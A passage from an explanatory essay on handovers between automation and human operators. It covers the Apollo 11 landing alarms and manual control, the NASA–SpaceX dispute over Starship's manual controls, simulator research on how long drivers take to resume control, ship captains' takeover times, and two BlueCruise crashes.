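Its radio messages reported that the pilot was incapacitated, but according to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were able to fly. They chose to leave the system in charge. They were in cloud and ice over mountains, and they did not know why the pressure had failed. The operator also pointed out that pilots who switch off the emergency system lose all of its help.

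The pilots had veto control throughout, because they could disconnect the autopilot and fly the aircraft themselves. Leaving it engaged gave them time to monitor the pressure problem and their own condition, since they might have become less able to fly. This is sensible when the automation is working and the fault is elsewhere. Communication went less well, because Autoland's designers had assumed that an emergency activation meant the pilot was incapacitated. Controllers therefore had to plan around a wrong report while the pilots, who could have corrected it, were busy in the cockpit. One successful landing is very little evidence of the system's reliability.

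### Apollo 11 and the computer alarms

During the Apollo 11 landing in July 1969, the reliability of the automatic system was in doubt. *The First Lunar Landing* (Jones, 1995) presents the transcript of the descent alongside comments by the crew and engineers. Neil Armstrong flew the lander, *Eagle*, while Buzz Aldrin read out the instruments. Mission Control in Houston received many of the same readings by radio, with a delay of about 1.3 seconds each way.

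The guidance computer flew the descent in stages, each with its own program. Ragsdale explains in *Apollo Lunar Landing GN&C Lessons Learned* (2019) that program P63 slowed the lander from orbital speed. P64 then tilted it more upright so the crew could see the landing site, and guided it towards a point 100 feet above the target. The pilot could choose among three programs for the final landing.

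The main events were as follows, counted back from touchdown:

| Time before touchdown | Height | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 min 30 s | 50,000 ft | The engine starts under P63 |
| 7 min 15 s | 33,500 ft | The first alarm, number 1202, appears |
| 6 min 48 s | Not called out | Houston tells the crew to continue |
| 4 min 6 s | About 7,000 ft | P64 starts and the landing site comes into view |
| 3 min 33 s | Just over 3,000 ft | Houston gives the "go" for landing |
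| 3 min 22 s | Just under 3,000 ft | Alarm 1201 appears |
| 3 min 16 s | About 2,000 ft | Houston tells the crew to continue |
| 2 min 19 s | About 450 ft | Armstrong switches to P66 |
| 1 min 10 s | 160 ft | The low-fuel light comes on |
| 39 s | About 60 ft | Houston calls "60 seconds" |
| 10 s | Under 20 ft | Houston calls "30 seconds" |

These times are approximate. Jones found a 13-second error in the transcript's time for one event. NASA's mission report puts the 1202 alarm 36 seconds later than the transcript does, which would be after Houston had answered it.

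Both alarms meant that the computer had too much to do. *Eagle* had one radar pointing down at the surface and another for finding the command ship if the crew aborted. Both were on, and according to Ragsdale they were sending more data than the computer could process in time. The software ran tasks by priority, so it dropped less important work and kept the guidance running.

The crew saw only an alarm number. Armstrong reported it and, 16 seconds later, asked Houston what it meant. Houston answered 11 seconds after that, once Steve Bales, the 26-year-old controller responsible for the lander's guidance, had judged that the overload did not endanger the landing.

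Bales could answer so quickly because the controllers had prepared for such alarms after a mistake in training. In the last simulation before the mission, a 1201 alarm appeared and they ordered an unnecessary abort. Gene Kranz, the flight director, then had his team study the computer's alarms and work out which ones justified giving up a landing. Jack Garman, an engineer in a support room, kept the results on a handwritten list. During the real descent, the controllers only had to check the alarm against that list and make sure the guidance was still working.

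Houston answered the second type of alarm, the 1201, even faster. It replied "same type" in six seconds, more than two of which were radio delay. The quick answer mattered more this time because *Eagle* was less than 3,000 feet up and falling at 50 to 70 feet a second. At the first alarm, the crew had over seven minutes before landing and could still have aborted easily after half a minute's thought.

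The list did not reach everyone who needed it. Aldrin, who handled the lander's systems, later said nobody had told him about the possible alarms and that he was "very much in the dark". But he noticed that the alarm tended to appear when he displayed the time left in the braking phase, so he stopped calling up that display and asked Houston for the figure instead.

The quick "go" prevented a needless abort, but the harmless alarms still used up time. P64 was supposed to let Armstrong inspect the landing site and move the target with small hand controller inputs. He told NASA's debriefers that the crew spent this period clearing alarms and checking that they could continue, and looked out properly only below 2,000 feet. By then almost a minute had passed since the site came into view.

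Armstrong also recalled that crews in simulations expected failures and were "spring-loaded to the abort position", while on the real flight they were inclined to land. That inclination helped with an alarm that turned out to be harmless, but it would have been dangerous if the computer had really been losing track of the lander. The list gave the controllers a reason to continue that did not depend on anyone's wish to land.

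### Height runs out, and then fuel

Dividing each height the crew called out by the descent rate they gave with it shows how long the lander would have taken to reach the surface at that rate. An airliner descending at a steady 12 feet a second is shown for comparison.

| Height | *Eagle*'s descent rate | *Eagle*'s time to the surface | Airliner's time to the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 ft | 100 ft/s | 50 s | 417 s |
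| 3,000 ft | 70 ft/s | 43 s | 250 s |
| 1,000 ft | 30 ft/s | 33 s | 83 s |
| 540 ft | 15 ft/s | 36 s | 45 s |
| 100 ft | 3.5 ft/s | 29 s | 8 s |

The airliner's remaining time shrinks in proportion to its height. *Eagle* slowed as it descended, so at 100 feet it was still about half a minute from the surface. Its pilot could gain more time by slowing the descent further, but that used more fuel.

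Armstrong did this when he saw that the computer was taking the lander towards a rocky area beside West Crater, which was about 165 metres across and surrounded by boulders up to two or three metres in size. Stopping short of it would have been difficult, and he could not see well enough to descend steeply in front of it, so he decided to fly over it.

The manoeuvre was gentle. *Eagle* was leaning back by about 18 degrees so that its engine would slow its forward motion. Armstrong reduced the angle to about 5 degrees, so the lander kept most of its speed. At 58 feet a second, it could cross the crater in about nine seconds. Once past the crater, he tilted the lander back again to slow down and looked for a smoother place. The engine burned for 36 seconds longer than planned, almost entirely because of this detour.

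The low-fuel light came on when a sensor indicated that 5.6% of the propellant was left. It started a 94-second countdown to what the crew called "bingo", when they would have to abort at once unless they could land within 20 seconds. Houston's calls of "60 seconds" and "30 seconds" gave the time left until bingo, not until the tanks were empty. *Eagle* landed with about 20 seconds left on that countdown.

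Armstrong's best option at bingo depended on his height. Paul Fjeld, a contributor to Jones's commentary, explains that a crew above 100 feet would have had to abort. Between 70 and 100 feet, continuing would have been risky and might have loaded the landing legs to their limit. At 50 feet, with no sideways motion and a good spot below, the crew could have continued, so landing had become a better option than aborting near the surface.

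Running out of fuel close to the ground would not necessarily have been fatal. Armstrong later said that, with the lander steady, he could have let it fall from a fairly good height, perhaps forty feet. According to Fjeld, the landing legs were designed for a drop of at most ten feet. A lander falling from forty feet would hit the ground twice as fast as one falling from ten, so Armstrong was assuming it could withstand much more than its design limit. He may have meant that the crew would survive, not that the lander could take off again.

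The fuel warning light also came on almost 30 seconds too soon, according to Fjeld, because propellant sloshing in the tanks uncovered the sensor. During their last minute, the crew therefore had more time left than their clock showed. The same thing happened on Apollo 12, and engineers later fitted baffles in the tanks to reduce the sloshing.

### What Armstrong took over

Armstrong's landing is often called manual, but the computer continued to control the engine. The three programs for the final landing divided the work differently:

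| Program | Direction and forward speed | Descent rate and engine |
|---|---|---|
| P65 | The computer removes all sideways and forward motion | The computer holds a descent of 3 feet a second |
| P66 | The pilot tilts the lander to move it | The pilot selects a descent rate, and the computer works the throttle to hold it |
| P67 | The pilot tilts the lander to move it | The pilot works the throttle |

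In P66, each click of a switch changed the descent rate by one foot per second. The computer also held the lander's angle when the pilot released the controller. P66 was thus partly redirection and partly flying by hand. Armstrong could concentrate on finding a place to land and getting there, while Aldrin read out height and speed.

NASA had tried giving pilots more to do with P67, but dropped it before Apollo 11 because simulations showed the workload was too high. All six landings used P66, which pilots usually started at around 500 feet. NASA eventually removed the other two programs from the computer.

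*Pilot Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness During Lunar Landing Mode Transitions* (Hainley, Duda and colleagues, 2013) reports experiments in which people flew approaches in a lunar-landing simulator. The autopilot flew first, and the subjects then switched to one of three manual modes, which differed in how much they had to control by hand. After the switch, their workload rose and their situation awareness fell, and both effects were larger when they had more to control. The effects may be smaller or larger in a real landing, where the pilot's life is at risk. But the result supports NASA's reason for dropping P67, which was that a pilot who also has to manage the throttle has less attention for avoiding boulders.

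Ragsdale thinks *Eagle* would probably have crashed if Armstrong had left the computer in charge, because the computer's estimate of its position was off by about four miles. The computer could aim accurately at its chosen coordinates, but it had no information about the terrain there. Instead of taking over, the crew could have moved the target during P64, but they were occupied with the alarms.

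It is also uncertain where the computer was heading. Armstrong judged this from marks on his window and an angle that Aldrin read out, but the lander was rocking and the numbers were up to two seconds old. According to Fjeld, later analysis put the computer's target more than 500 feet from where Armstrong thought it was. Armstrong had good reason to take over given what he could see, but P65 might not have put *Eagle* among the boulders. No crewed landing ever used P65, so we can't tell from the six manual landings whether automatic ones would have worked.

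A handover can also be hard to reverse. On Apollo 11, a pilot who had selected P66 could not go back to P65. Aldrin later wondered whether a pilot could have flown by hand to a new place and then let the computer stop the remaining motion. Armstrong replied that he had not practised this, so he would probably not have chosen it. Before the later flights, engineers improved P66 so that the pilot could switch back and forth between manual and automatic control of horizontal speed. None of the commanders used this feature. They had learned to fly the whole last stage by hand and apparently saw no reason to change method just above the surface.

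Armstrong had also prepared for the handover. Before reaching 3,000 feet, he switched briefly to manual attitude control, confirmed that the lander responded, and returned control to the computer. He had spent 285 hours in lander simulators. When he took over for good, he still had more than two minutes of flying left.

In 1982, the crew of the third Space Shuttle mission, STS-3, had far less time to get used to the controls. They let the automatic landing system, which never completed a landing in the Shuttle's 135 flights, fly down to about 125 feet. According to Ragsdale, switching to manual control at that height produced a severe pilot-induced oscillation, a rocking motion that starts when a pilot's corrections lag behind the aircraft, so that each one makes the next error larger. On later flights, the pilots took over much higher, when the Shuttle had slowed below the speed of sound,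 and flew by hand to the runway. The STS-3 landing shows why an automatic system that works until the last few seconds can leave a pilot worse off than one that hands over early, though a single case can't establish a safe minimum height.

### How long it takes to move aside

The time needed to avoid an obstacle on the Moon also has a physical part, which no amount of skill removes. Imagine a lander hovering over a boulder. To move sideways, the pilot tilts it so that part of the engine's thrust pushes it across, and halfway there tilts it the other way to stop. With distance *d*, tilt angle *θ* and lunar gravity *g* of 1.62 metres per second squared, the shortest time for the move is

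*t* = 2 √( *d* / (*g* tan *θ*) ).

At a tilt of 10 degrees, moving 100 metres takes 37 seconds and moving 50 metres takes 26. Doubling the tilt to 20 degrees shortens the 100-metre move to 26 seconds, but a tall craft near the ground may not be able to lean that far safely. Real moves take longer because these figures leave out the time to notice the boulder, choose a new place and tilt the craft. Armstrong avoided the first half of such a move, in which the craft speeds up, because *Eagle* was already travelling forward.

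A pilot who first sees a hazard ten seconds before touchdown cannot fly around it, even with manual controls. The pilot can only land on it, hover until the craft can reach a better spot, or climb. Manual control helps the crew avoid obstacles only if they can see the landing site early and still have enough fuel to go elsewhere.

### The dispute over Starship's controls

NASA plans to return people to the Moon in 2028 in a lander built by either SpaceX or Blue Origin. SpaceX's lander, a version of its Starship, will be 171 feet tall, compared with 23 feet for *Eagle*. The planned sites near the south pole are also more difficult. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026) reports slopes of up to 20 degrees in the region, while NASA requires the landers to tolerate a tilt of only 8 degrees. Whether a Starship stays upright could therefore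 depend on the spot chosen in the last minutes.

NASA requires crewed vehicles to let the crew take manual control in every phase of flight. In March 2026, the agency's independent inspector general reported that NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether Starship's design meets the intent of this rule. The word "intent" suggests that SpaceX offers the crew some control but NASA doubts it is enough. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) reports that NASA's own tracking of the risk showed "a worsening trend".

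Ars Technica's *NASA and SpaceX disagree about manual controls for lunar lander* (2026) notes that NASA and the companies had said little about their work on the landers. The two sides' technical arguments are therefore known mostly through the auditors. Lega Nerd's *La NASA e SpaceX litigano sui controlli manuali di Starship* (2026), an Italian account of the report, says SpaceX wants to rely almost entirely on automatic flight, while NASA wants astronauts to be able to take over if necessary.

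SpaceX won a similar argument earlier, when NASA waived the manual-control requirement for Crew Dragon, the capsule that takes astronauts to the International Space Station. Lega Nerd describes the outcome as a compromise in which the crew can fly the capsule through its touchscreens. Both accounts can be true if the waiver covered only some phases of flight or parts of the requirement.

The inspector general objects to repeating this with Starship, which will have no flight record at the Moon comparable to Dragon's. A cargo version of Dragon had flown for years before the capsule carried anyone. SpaceX must first land a Starship on the Moon without a crew, but SpacePolicyOnline adds that the test craft may leave out the life-support system, airlocks and elevator, so it would not weigh the same as the one that carries astronauts.

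A single landing would be weak evidence of safety. NASA's threshold for the risk of losing a crew during lunar operations on the first two missions is about 1 in 40, according to Spaceflight Now. If landing alone had to meet that threshold, engineers would need about 120 landings in a row without a failure to show it with 95% confidence from test flights only, because a craft that fails on average once in 40 attempts has roughly a 5% chance of surviving that many. No programme will fly that many tests, so SpaceX must rely mostly on simulations and tests of individual parts, which work best for failures that engineers thought to include.

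There is still a serious case for automation. Ragsdale points out that many of Apollo's difficulties came from primitive computers, which no longer limit landers. A modern lander can carry sensors that compare the ground with stored maps, which addresses the fault that sent *Eagle* four miles too far. Software also needs no time to regain situation awareness. And the Apollo record supports manual control less than it seems to. The pilots used P66 in all six landings, but they usually planned to, so this does not prove the claim in *The Mars Tax*, a Space Review essay critical of Starship, that backup manual controls "had to be engaged" each time.

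Manual control also works only for crews who have practised it. According to The Space Review, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned in 2025 that delays to Starship could leave astronauts without enough time or suitable facilities to train on its controls. This could increase the chance of losing the vehicle and crew during landing. Starship is more than seven times as tall as *Eagle*, and an untrained pilot who takes over late might turn a safe automatic landing into a repeat of STS-3.

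The strongest reason to let a crew take over is that the automation may be wrong in a way its designers did not expect. The audit, quoted by ArcaMax, calls manual control "part of an essential crew survival strategy". NASA has no way to rescue a crew on the Moon or in orbit around it. *Eagle*'s crew could leave their descent stage behind and escape with a separate engine. Starship lands and takes off as one vehicle, so a fault in its main propulsion could disable both the landing and the escape.

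Both Apollo 11 and the calculations for moving sideways suggest that the useful controls are those that act early. A crew could pick a new target from several hundred metres up, hold a slow descent while they look, or order an abort. In each case the computer would still balance the craft and run the engines, as it partly did in P66. Full hand-flying would protect against a few more failures, including a computer that holds the wrong attitude, but it would require much more training and a much higher workload. It is unclear from a requirement for "manual control" in all phases alone which of these the crew must have, so the two sides may partly be disagreeing about what it means.

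Changing the lander's design becomes slow and expensive after the *critical design review*. The inspector general warned that automatic landing could become the only method available if the sides reach that review without agreeing on manual control. SpaceX might then ask for a waiver to keep to the schedule. NASA agreed to re-examine the Crew Dragon waiver for lessons. The main decisions about manual control of Blue Origin's lander were still open.

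A later article by NASA's inspector general's office, *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA’s Return to the Moon*, still describes the disagreement as unresolved. NASA has since revised both companies' contracts and no longer assigns either lander to a particular landing. SpaceX will add two demonstrations of its crew cabin, and Blue Origin will add tests with people at the controls. The announcement of these changes does not mention a settlement on Starship's manual controls. Jeremy Parsons, who manages the Artemis programme, says in CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* that NASA will wait "as long as possible" before choosing between the landers. Waiting gives the agency more test results to compare, but it may leave astronauts less time to train on the chosen lander's controls.

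## How long people take to resume control: the driving experiments

Driving experiments provide much better data on how long people usually take to resume control than the six crewed Moon landings, which were all flown by highly trained pilots. Researchers can put dozens of ordinary drivers in a simulator, stage the same emergency for each, and time their responses to a fraction of a second.

The experiments cover two levels of automation. Under *partial automation*, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and step in when necessary. Under *conditional automation*, the driver may read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request.

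### A typical experiment

Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, describe a typical experiment at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. The 57 participants sat in a fixed seat with a steering wheel and pedals, facing three large screens, and wore glasses that tracked their eye movements. The researchers explained the system and gave everyone a practice drive. Each session then had five steps:

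1. The car drove itself along a straight two-lane motorway for 30 to 60 seconds.
2. Meanwhile, the driver did a memory task. In its hardest version, a blue box moved around a display, and the driver pressed a button whenever it returned to its position of two steps earlier.
3. Seven seconds before the car would have run into a crash ahead, three beeps sounded and a text alert appeared on the windscreen. At the speed limit of 100 km/h, the crash was then 194 metres away.
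4. The driver took control, changed lanes to pass the crash, and gave control back to the car.
5. The driver filled in a questionnaire about how risky the takeover had felt and how many seconds more or less would have been better.

Each driver did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three levels of difficulty in the memory task. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour one condition. They recorded the steering, pedals, speed and position of the car from 30 seconds before each request until the end of the lane change. They used these records to calculate the takeover time and how close the car came to a collision.

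The sessions produced 513 takeovers, of which the researchers analysed 466. They dropped 31 because of incomplete questionnaires or faulty equipment, and 16 because the driver took control before the request or forgot to press the switch that changes the driving mode. Some of those 16 were failed handovers, so the results slightly overstate how well the drivers performed.

### What makes drivers faster or slower

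Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 such experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. The experiments yielded 520 mean takeover times, one for each group of drivers in each condition. The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

Much of this range comes from the tasks experimenters set. The longest mean came from an experiment in which the request started a 60-second countdown, and drivers used about a third of it. In another, people had to brake when a bright red stop sign appeared, and took 0.87 seconds on average.

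To isolate the effect of each factor, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiment. These were the average differences:

| Change in conditions | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with being alert and having no other task | +1.19 s* |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s* |
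| Looking at a screen or text without holding anything | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s* |
| A takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| A second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| A sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s* |

*Five or fewer experiments.

Drivers holding a device take much longer to resume control because they have to put it down and move both hands to the wheel. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which this movement took longer than noticing and understanding the request. Listening or talking had no significant effect on mean takeover time. A purely visual request works badly because a driver looking at a screen can miss it.

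Age had no consistent effect on takeover time, even though some experiments compared people aged about 20 and about 70. Older people react more slowly in simple laboratory tests, but they may compensate by driving more cautiously or by paying less attention to the distracting task. Their takeover time also depends on how soon they choose to act, which reflex tests don't measure.

Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model in which the effects multiply. Its baseline is a driver in a conditionally automated car who is looking at a screen but holding nothing, hears a request to take over, has at most eight seconds before a collision and has no other traffic to consider. The model predicts that this driver will take a mean of 2.15 seconds to resume control. The mean rises to 2.71 seconds if the driver is holding a device, 2.58 if there is other traffic, and 3.25 if both are true. Under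 partial automation the baseline falls to 1.62 seconds, probably in part because these drivers are supposed to be watching the road.

In conditions where drivers took longer on average to resume control, their times also tended to vary more. Across the experiments, the correlation between the mean and the standard deviation was 0.82. Holding a phone may therefore delay the slowest drivers by much more than the average delay of 1.33 seconds. Zhang and colleagues warn that manufacturers cannot use these results to determine a safe time budget, because the analysis used means and crashes depend on the slowest drivers.

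### Why drivers with more time respond later

The largest increase in the table comes from a longer time budget. This looks odd, because a driver's reflexes do not slow down when the obstacle is further away. Christian Gold and his colleagues at the Technical University of Munich examined this effect in an early and influential experiment, reported in *Take over!* (Gold, Damböck et al., 2013). They gave inattentive drivers either 5 or 7 seconds to take control, and compared them with people who had been driving by hand. With less time, drivers decided and reacted faster but generally did worse.

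The 2026 review by Liang and colleagues gives the takeover times from this experiment alongside those from later ones. These include experiments by Shahini and colleagues (2023) and Wu and colleagues (2024), who tested a wider range of budgets. Subtracting the mean takeover time from the budget gives the time the average driver had left:

| Experiment | Time budget | Mean takeover time | Time left |
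|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues, 120 km/h | 5 s | 2.10 s | 2.90 s |
| | 7 s | 2.89 s | 4.11 s |
| Shahini and colleagues, 64 km/h | 5 s | 2.05 s | 2.95 s |
| | 8 s | 2.45 s | 5.55 s |
| | 10 s | 2.60 s | 7.40 s |
| Wu and colleagues, 60 km/h | 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| | 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| | 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| | 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

With two extra seconds of warning, Gold's drivers made their first input 0.8 seconds later, which left them 1.2 more seconds to avoid the obstacle. Some experiments found no such delay. Clark and Feng (2017), also listed in the review, measured response times of 2.07 seconds with a budget of 4.5 seconds and 1.91 seconds with a budget of 7.5.

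Zhang and colleagues explain the delay by separating how fast drivers can act from how fast they want to. Drivers with only a few seconds brake or swerve at once, while those with more time first check the mirrors, look for a gap in the next lane and return the seat to a driving position. These steps lengthen the takeover time but make the later manoeuvre safer. A short takeover time can therefore be a sign of danger, because it often means the driver had to act before looking.

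The extra distance also makes the manoeuvre easier. Suppose Gold's car keeps its speed of 120 km/h until the driver's first input and then brakes evenly to a stop. With 2.90 seconds left, it has 97 metres and must brake at 5.7 m/s², while with 4.11 seconds left it has 137 metres and needs only 4.1 m/s². The harder braking may be impossible on a wet road and leaves the driver behind less time to react.

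Part of the delay may also come from how researchers calculate the mean. Zhang and colleagues note that the reported means exclude drivers who never responded, and that no recorded takeover time can be longer than the time to the collision. The illustrative drivers used earlier have lognormal takeover times with a median of 2.5 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5. If researchers leave out drivers who make no input before the limit, the recorded mean is 2.0 seconds for a 3-second budget, 2.5 for 5 seconds and 2.7 for 7 seconds. The drivers are the same in each case, but a shorter budget excludes more of the slow ones. With these assumptions, the effect accounts for about 0.2 of the 0.8 seconds in Gold's experiment, so most of the delay was probably real.

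Wan and Wu (2018), in *The Effects of Lead Time of Take-Over Request and Nondriving Tasks*, tested a much wider range of time budgets (3, 6, 10, 15, 30 and 60 seconds). Mean takeover times stayed between about 2 and 3 seconds, according to the 2026 review. Longer budgets made takeovers more stable and reduced accidents, but very long ones did not significantly improve safety further. Considering efficiency as well as safety, Wan and Wu judged 10 seconds acceptable.

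Their drivers responded within a few seconds even when they had a minute, while the drivers with a 60-second countdown took almost 20 seconds. This may be because people with a countdown know how long they can wait, whereas an alarm without one may sound urgent however far away the problem is. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this comparison can only suggest an explanation.

Takeover times vary most when nothing is urgent. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, cites a review in which drivers without time pressure took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer at the median, depending on what else they were doing. Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* describes an experiment by Neville Stanton and Alexander Eriksson in which 26 people drove a simulator at 70 mph and took over in their own time. They took between 1.9 and 25.7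 seconds, in which the car would travel about 60 and 800 metres respectively. The slowest driver might have been much faster in an emergency, but a car that measures only the delay can't distinguish a struggling driver from one in no hurry.

### The takeover buffer

Liang and colleagues add a takeover buffer to the takeover time so that the driver can complete the manoeuvre. Across ten experiments with both a recommended time budget and reported takeover times, the budget averaged 8.65 seconds and the takeover time 2.65, leaving an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. The buffers ranged from 3.9 seconds in an experiment by Körber and colleagues to 11.9 in one by Wu and colleagues.

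These recommendations depend heavily on which time budgets the researchers tested. In eight of the ten experiments, the recommended budget was the longest one tested or longer. Gold and colleagues, for example, tested 5 and 7 seconds and recommended at least 7. If they had also tested 9, they might have recommended that. The average of 6 seconds is therefore weak evidence about the best budget, and it may be too low for many situations.

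Liang and colleagues also suggest that people who take longer to respond need a longer buffer, since a difficult situation may cause both. This is plausible, but the ten experiments hardly support it. The correlation between takeover time and buffer is about 0.2, and it disappears without the experiment by Wu and colleagues.

Designers can also choose a buffer by setting an acceptable collision rate and finding the shortest buffer that meets it. The review cites an experiment by Li and colleagues (2021) that tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, and 4 seconds was the shortest that met the limit. The result depends on the limit, so designers who use this method have to state how much risk they accept.

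How much warning a driver needs also depends on speed. A car that slows by 5 metres per second every second must start braking 2.2 seconds before it would reach an obstacle at 80 km/h, and 3.6 seconds before at 130 km/h. This agrees with earlier work by Foghor Tanshi and Dirk Söffker, who found that a budget of 7 seconds suited speeds of 100 to 130 km/h but was too long at 80 km/h.

Liang and colleagues want the car to calculate a new time budget for each takeover by predicting how long the driver will need in that situation. Sensors in the wheel and pedals can show whether the driver's hands and feet are ready. Cameras can show where the driver is looking, but poor light or an obstructed view makes them less reliable. Heart-rate monitors and similar devices might reveal mental strain, though movement disturbs their readings.

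If the car underestimates how long a driver will need to take over, the driver has less time for the manoeuvre. Suppose the car predicts a takeover time of 2.5 seconds, adds a 4-second buffer, and issues the request 6.5 seconds before the obstacle. If the driver takes 5 seconds, only 1.5 seconds are left for the manoeuvre. A car that tailors the time budget to each driver could therefore be more dangerous than one with a generous fixed budget, if it shortens the budget for drivers it wrongly expects to be quick.

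### Can a request come too early?

Liang and colleagues expect takeover quality to follow an inverted U as the time budget grows. When the budget is shorter than the takeover time, drivers overreact or crash. Quality improves as they gain time to understand the situation and plan a manoeuvre. Beyond some point, extra time only makes the takeover inefficient, because drivers stop reading or resting earlier than necessary.

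Drivers may also stop taking such requests seriously. Someone who looks up and sees a clear road may think the request is a false alarm and go back to their phone. *A quantitative model of takeover request time budget for conditionally automated driving* (Tanshi and Söffker, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that gave drivers 8 seconds to take over at 70 to 80 km/h. The drivers delayed their response because the situation was simple and they had plenty of time. Tanshi and Söffker then tested shorter times on 83 young drivers. One group always had 7 seconds, while the others had 4 to 6, depending on the situation and whether they had already been through a takeover. Seven seconds suited two of the three situations.

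There is little evidence for the falling half of the curve. Liang and colleagues propose the curve, but nobody has yet measured its shape. They cite Huang and Pitts (2022) for the danger that early requests look like false alarms, but that study tested lead times of only 4 and 7 seconds. Wan and Wu tested lead times of up to a minute, and the review reports that safety levelled off rather than worsened. A longer delay before the driver's first input is harmless if the driver still has enough time afterwards.

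The curve also combines safety with comfort and efficiency, which may peak at different time budgets. In an experiment by Yin and Pan (2020), older people preferred a budget of 45 seconds to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues expect safety to remain high beyond the peak, and the decline to come mostly from efficiency and the driver's experience. A manufacturer that cares mainly about preventing crashes should therefore worry much more about giving drivers too little time than too much, unless early requests become so frequent that drivers ignore them.

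### From the simulator to the road

Takeover times from these experiments are uncertain guides to real traffic for several reasons. One is that researchers do not always time the same thing. Zhang and colleagues accepted experiments that stopped timing when the driver pressed a button, as well as those that required braking or steering. Some used an exact threshold for the steering angle, others its acceleration, and others just "an input". The same driver could therefore have several takeover times, though this matters less when researchers compare conditions within one experiment.

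Only 5 of the 129 experiments took place in real cars. Drivers in a simulator know they cannot get hurt, so they may be less eager to respond quickly. A study by Favarò and colleagues, cited in the 2026 review, gives some support for this. It covers 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, from which Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds in the mostly simulated experiments.

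But the difference between 1.14 and 2.72 seconds may come mainly from attention, so it doesn't show that ordinary drivers would be quicker on the road. Manufacturers often test with employees whose job is to watch the car and who expect it to make mistakes, while many simulator experiments deliberately give the driver a distracting task. If attention is the main cause, relying on the faster figure would be dangerous in a car whose owner is watching a film.

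Volunteers also know that something will happen. Tanshi and Söffker played the warning sound to all participants beforehand and had them practise switching between automatic and manual driving. In the Delft experiment, drivers were told to take over immediately when asked, and a request came within a minute of the start of each session. On a real motorway, a driver might go months before the first request.

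Repeated testing also lowers the average takeover time, although the first takeover is the one that matters in a rare emergency. Of the 129 experiments, 92 tested the same people under more than one condition, and Zhang and colleagues found that drivers were on average one second faster the second time. If a driver stayed at that faster speed, the average over nine takeovers would be about 0.9 seconds shorter than the first takeover.

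Long periods of automated driving may slow people further. Tanshi and Söffker cite a study in which drivers took longer to resume control the longer the car had been driving itself. Sessions of 30 to 60 seconds give participants little chance to become bored or sleepy. These differences probably make the experimental times shorter than those in real emergencies, while the lack of physical danger in a simulator may make them longer, and it is not known how far the two errors cancel out.

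### Minutes on a ship

Drivers are already sitting at the controls, but a ship's captain may be asleep in a cabin when the officer on watch calls for help. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), surveyed 47 captains about such calls as a guide to future autonomous ships, which might call a person in the same way. The captains estimated that reaching the bridge and understanding the situation took them 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes in routine cases. Some estimated up to 10 minutes for an emergency.

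In their most stressful call, the captains had about 8.1 minutes and took 3.1 minutes to be ready to take control. These times run until the captain is ready to decide, so they cover more than the takeover times measured in cars. The captains also reported the times from memory, and the sample was small. Still, the times show how much the distance to the controls matters. A ship travelling at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles in 5 minutes, the time 9 of the 47 captains said they needed.

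Experience made no difference to the estimates, but how captains received the information seemed to matter. In the most stressful calls, 27 of 37 captains rated the officer's handover as effective, while only 18 rated the bridge's automatic alarms and messages as effective. On a ship with nobody on watch, a captain called by a machine would have only those alarms and messages at first.

### Two crashes in which nobody took over

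In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, hit stationary vehicles on US motorways. BlueCruise only partly automates driving, so the drivers should have been watching the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) presented its findings on the crashes in March 2026. Skores reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that neither the drivers nor the automated systems braked or steered away in either crash.

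The first crash happened on 24 February in San Antonio, Texas, when a Ford Mach-E hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The NTSB concluded that the Ford's driver was probably looking at the navigation system. Investigators suspect that the Honda's driver was impaired. On 3 March in Philadelphia, another Mach-E was speeding when it hit two stationary vehicles and a passing one, killing two people. Its driver was drunk and using a phone, and cannabis may have made the impairment worse.

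The experiments reveal little about such drivers, because each of the 520 means describes people who did respond, and these two never took over. The 1.62 seconds that Zhang and colleagues' model predicts for partial automation is also a prediction for sober volunteers who know that researchers are watching. Two crashes are too few to show how often drivers fail to respond, but even a small share of such cases would matter more to safety than a difference of a few tenths of a second in the mean takeover time.

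BlueCruise has a camera-based system that is meant to detect when a driver stops watching the road, but the NTSB found that it let glances away from the road go undetected. Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". These findings can both be true, because the equipment may have worked as Ford designed it even though drivers relied on BlueCruise to detect a stopped car, a task the design left to them.

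The NTSB asked Ford and federal regulators for better driver monitoring and stronger rules for partial automation. It also wants better crash data, because no federal rule requires these systems to record what happens in a crash. Such records could show how long real drivers without practice take to respond to an unexpected request, and how many never respond.

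## Why the first action is not yet control: awareness, surprise and skill

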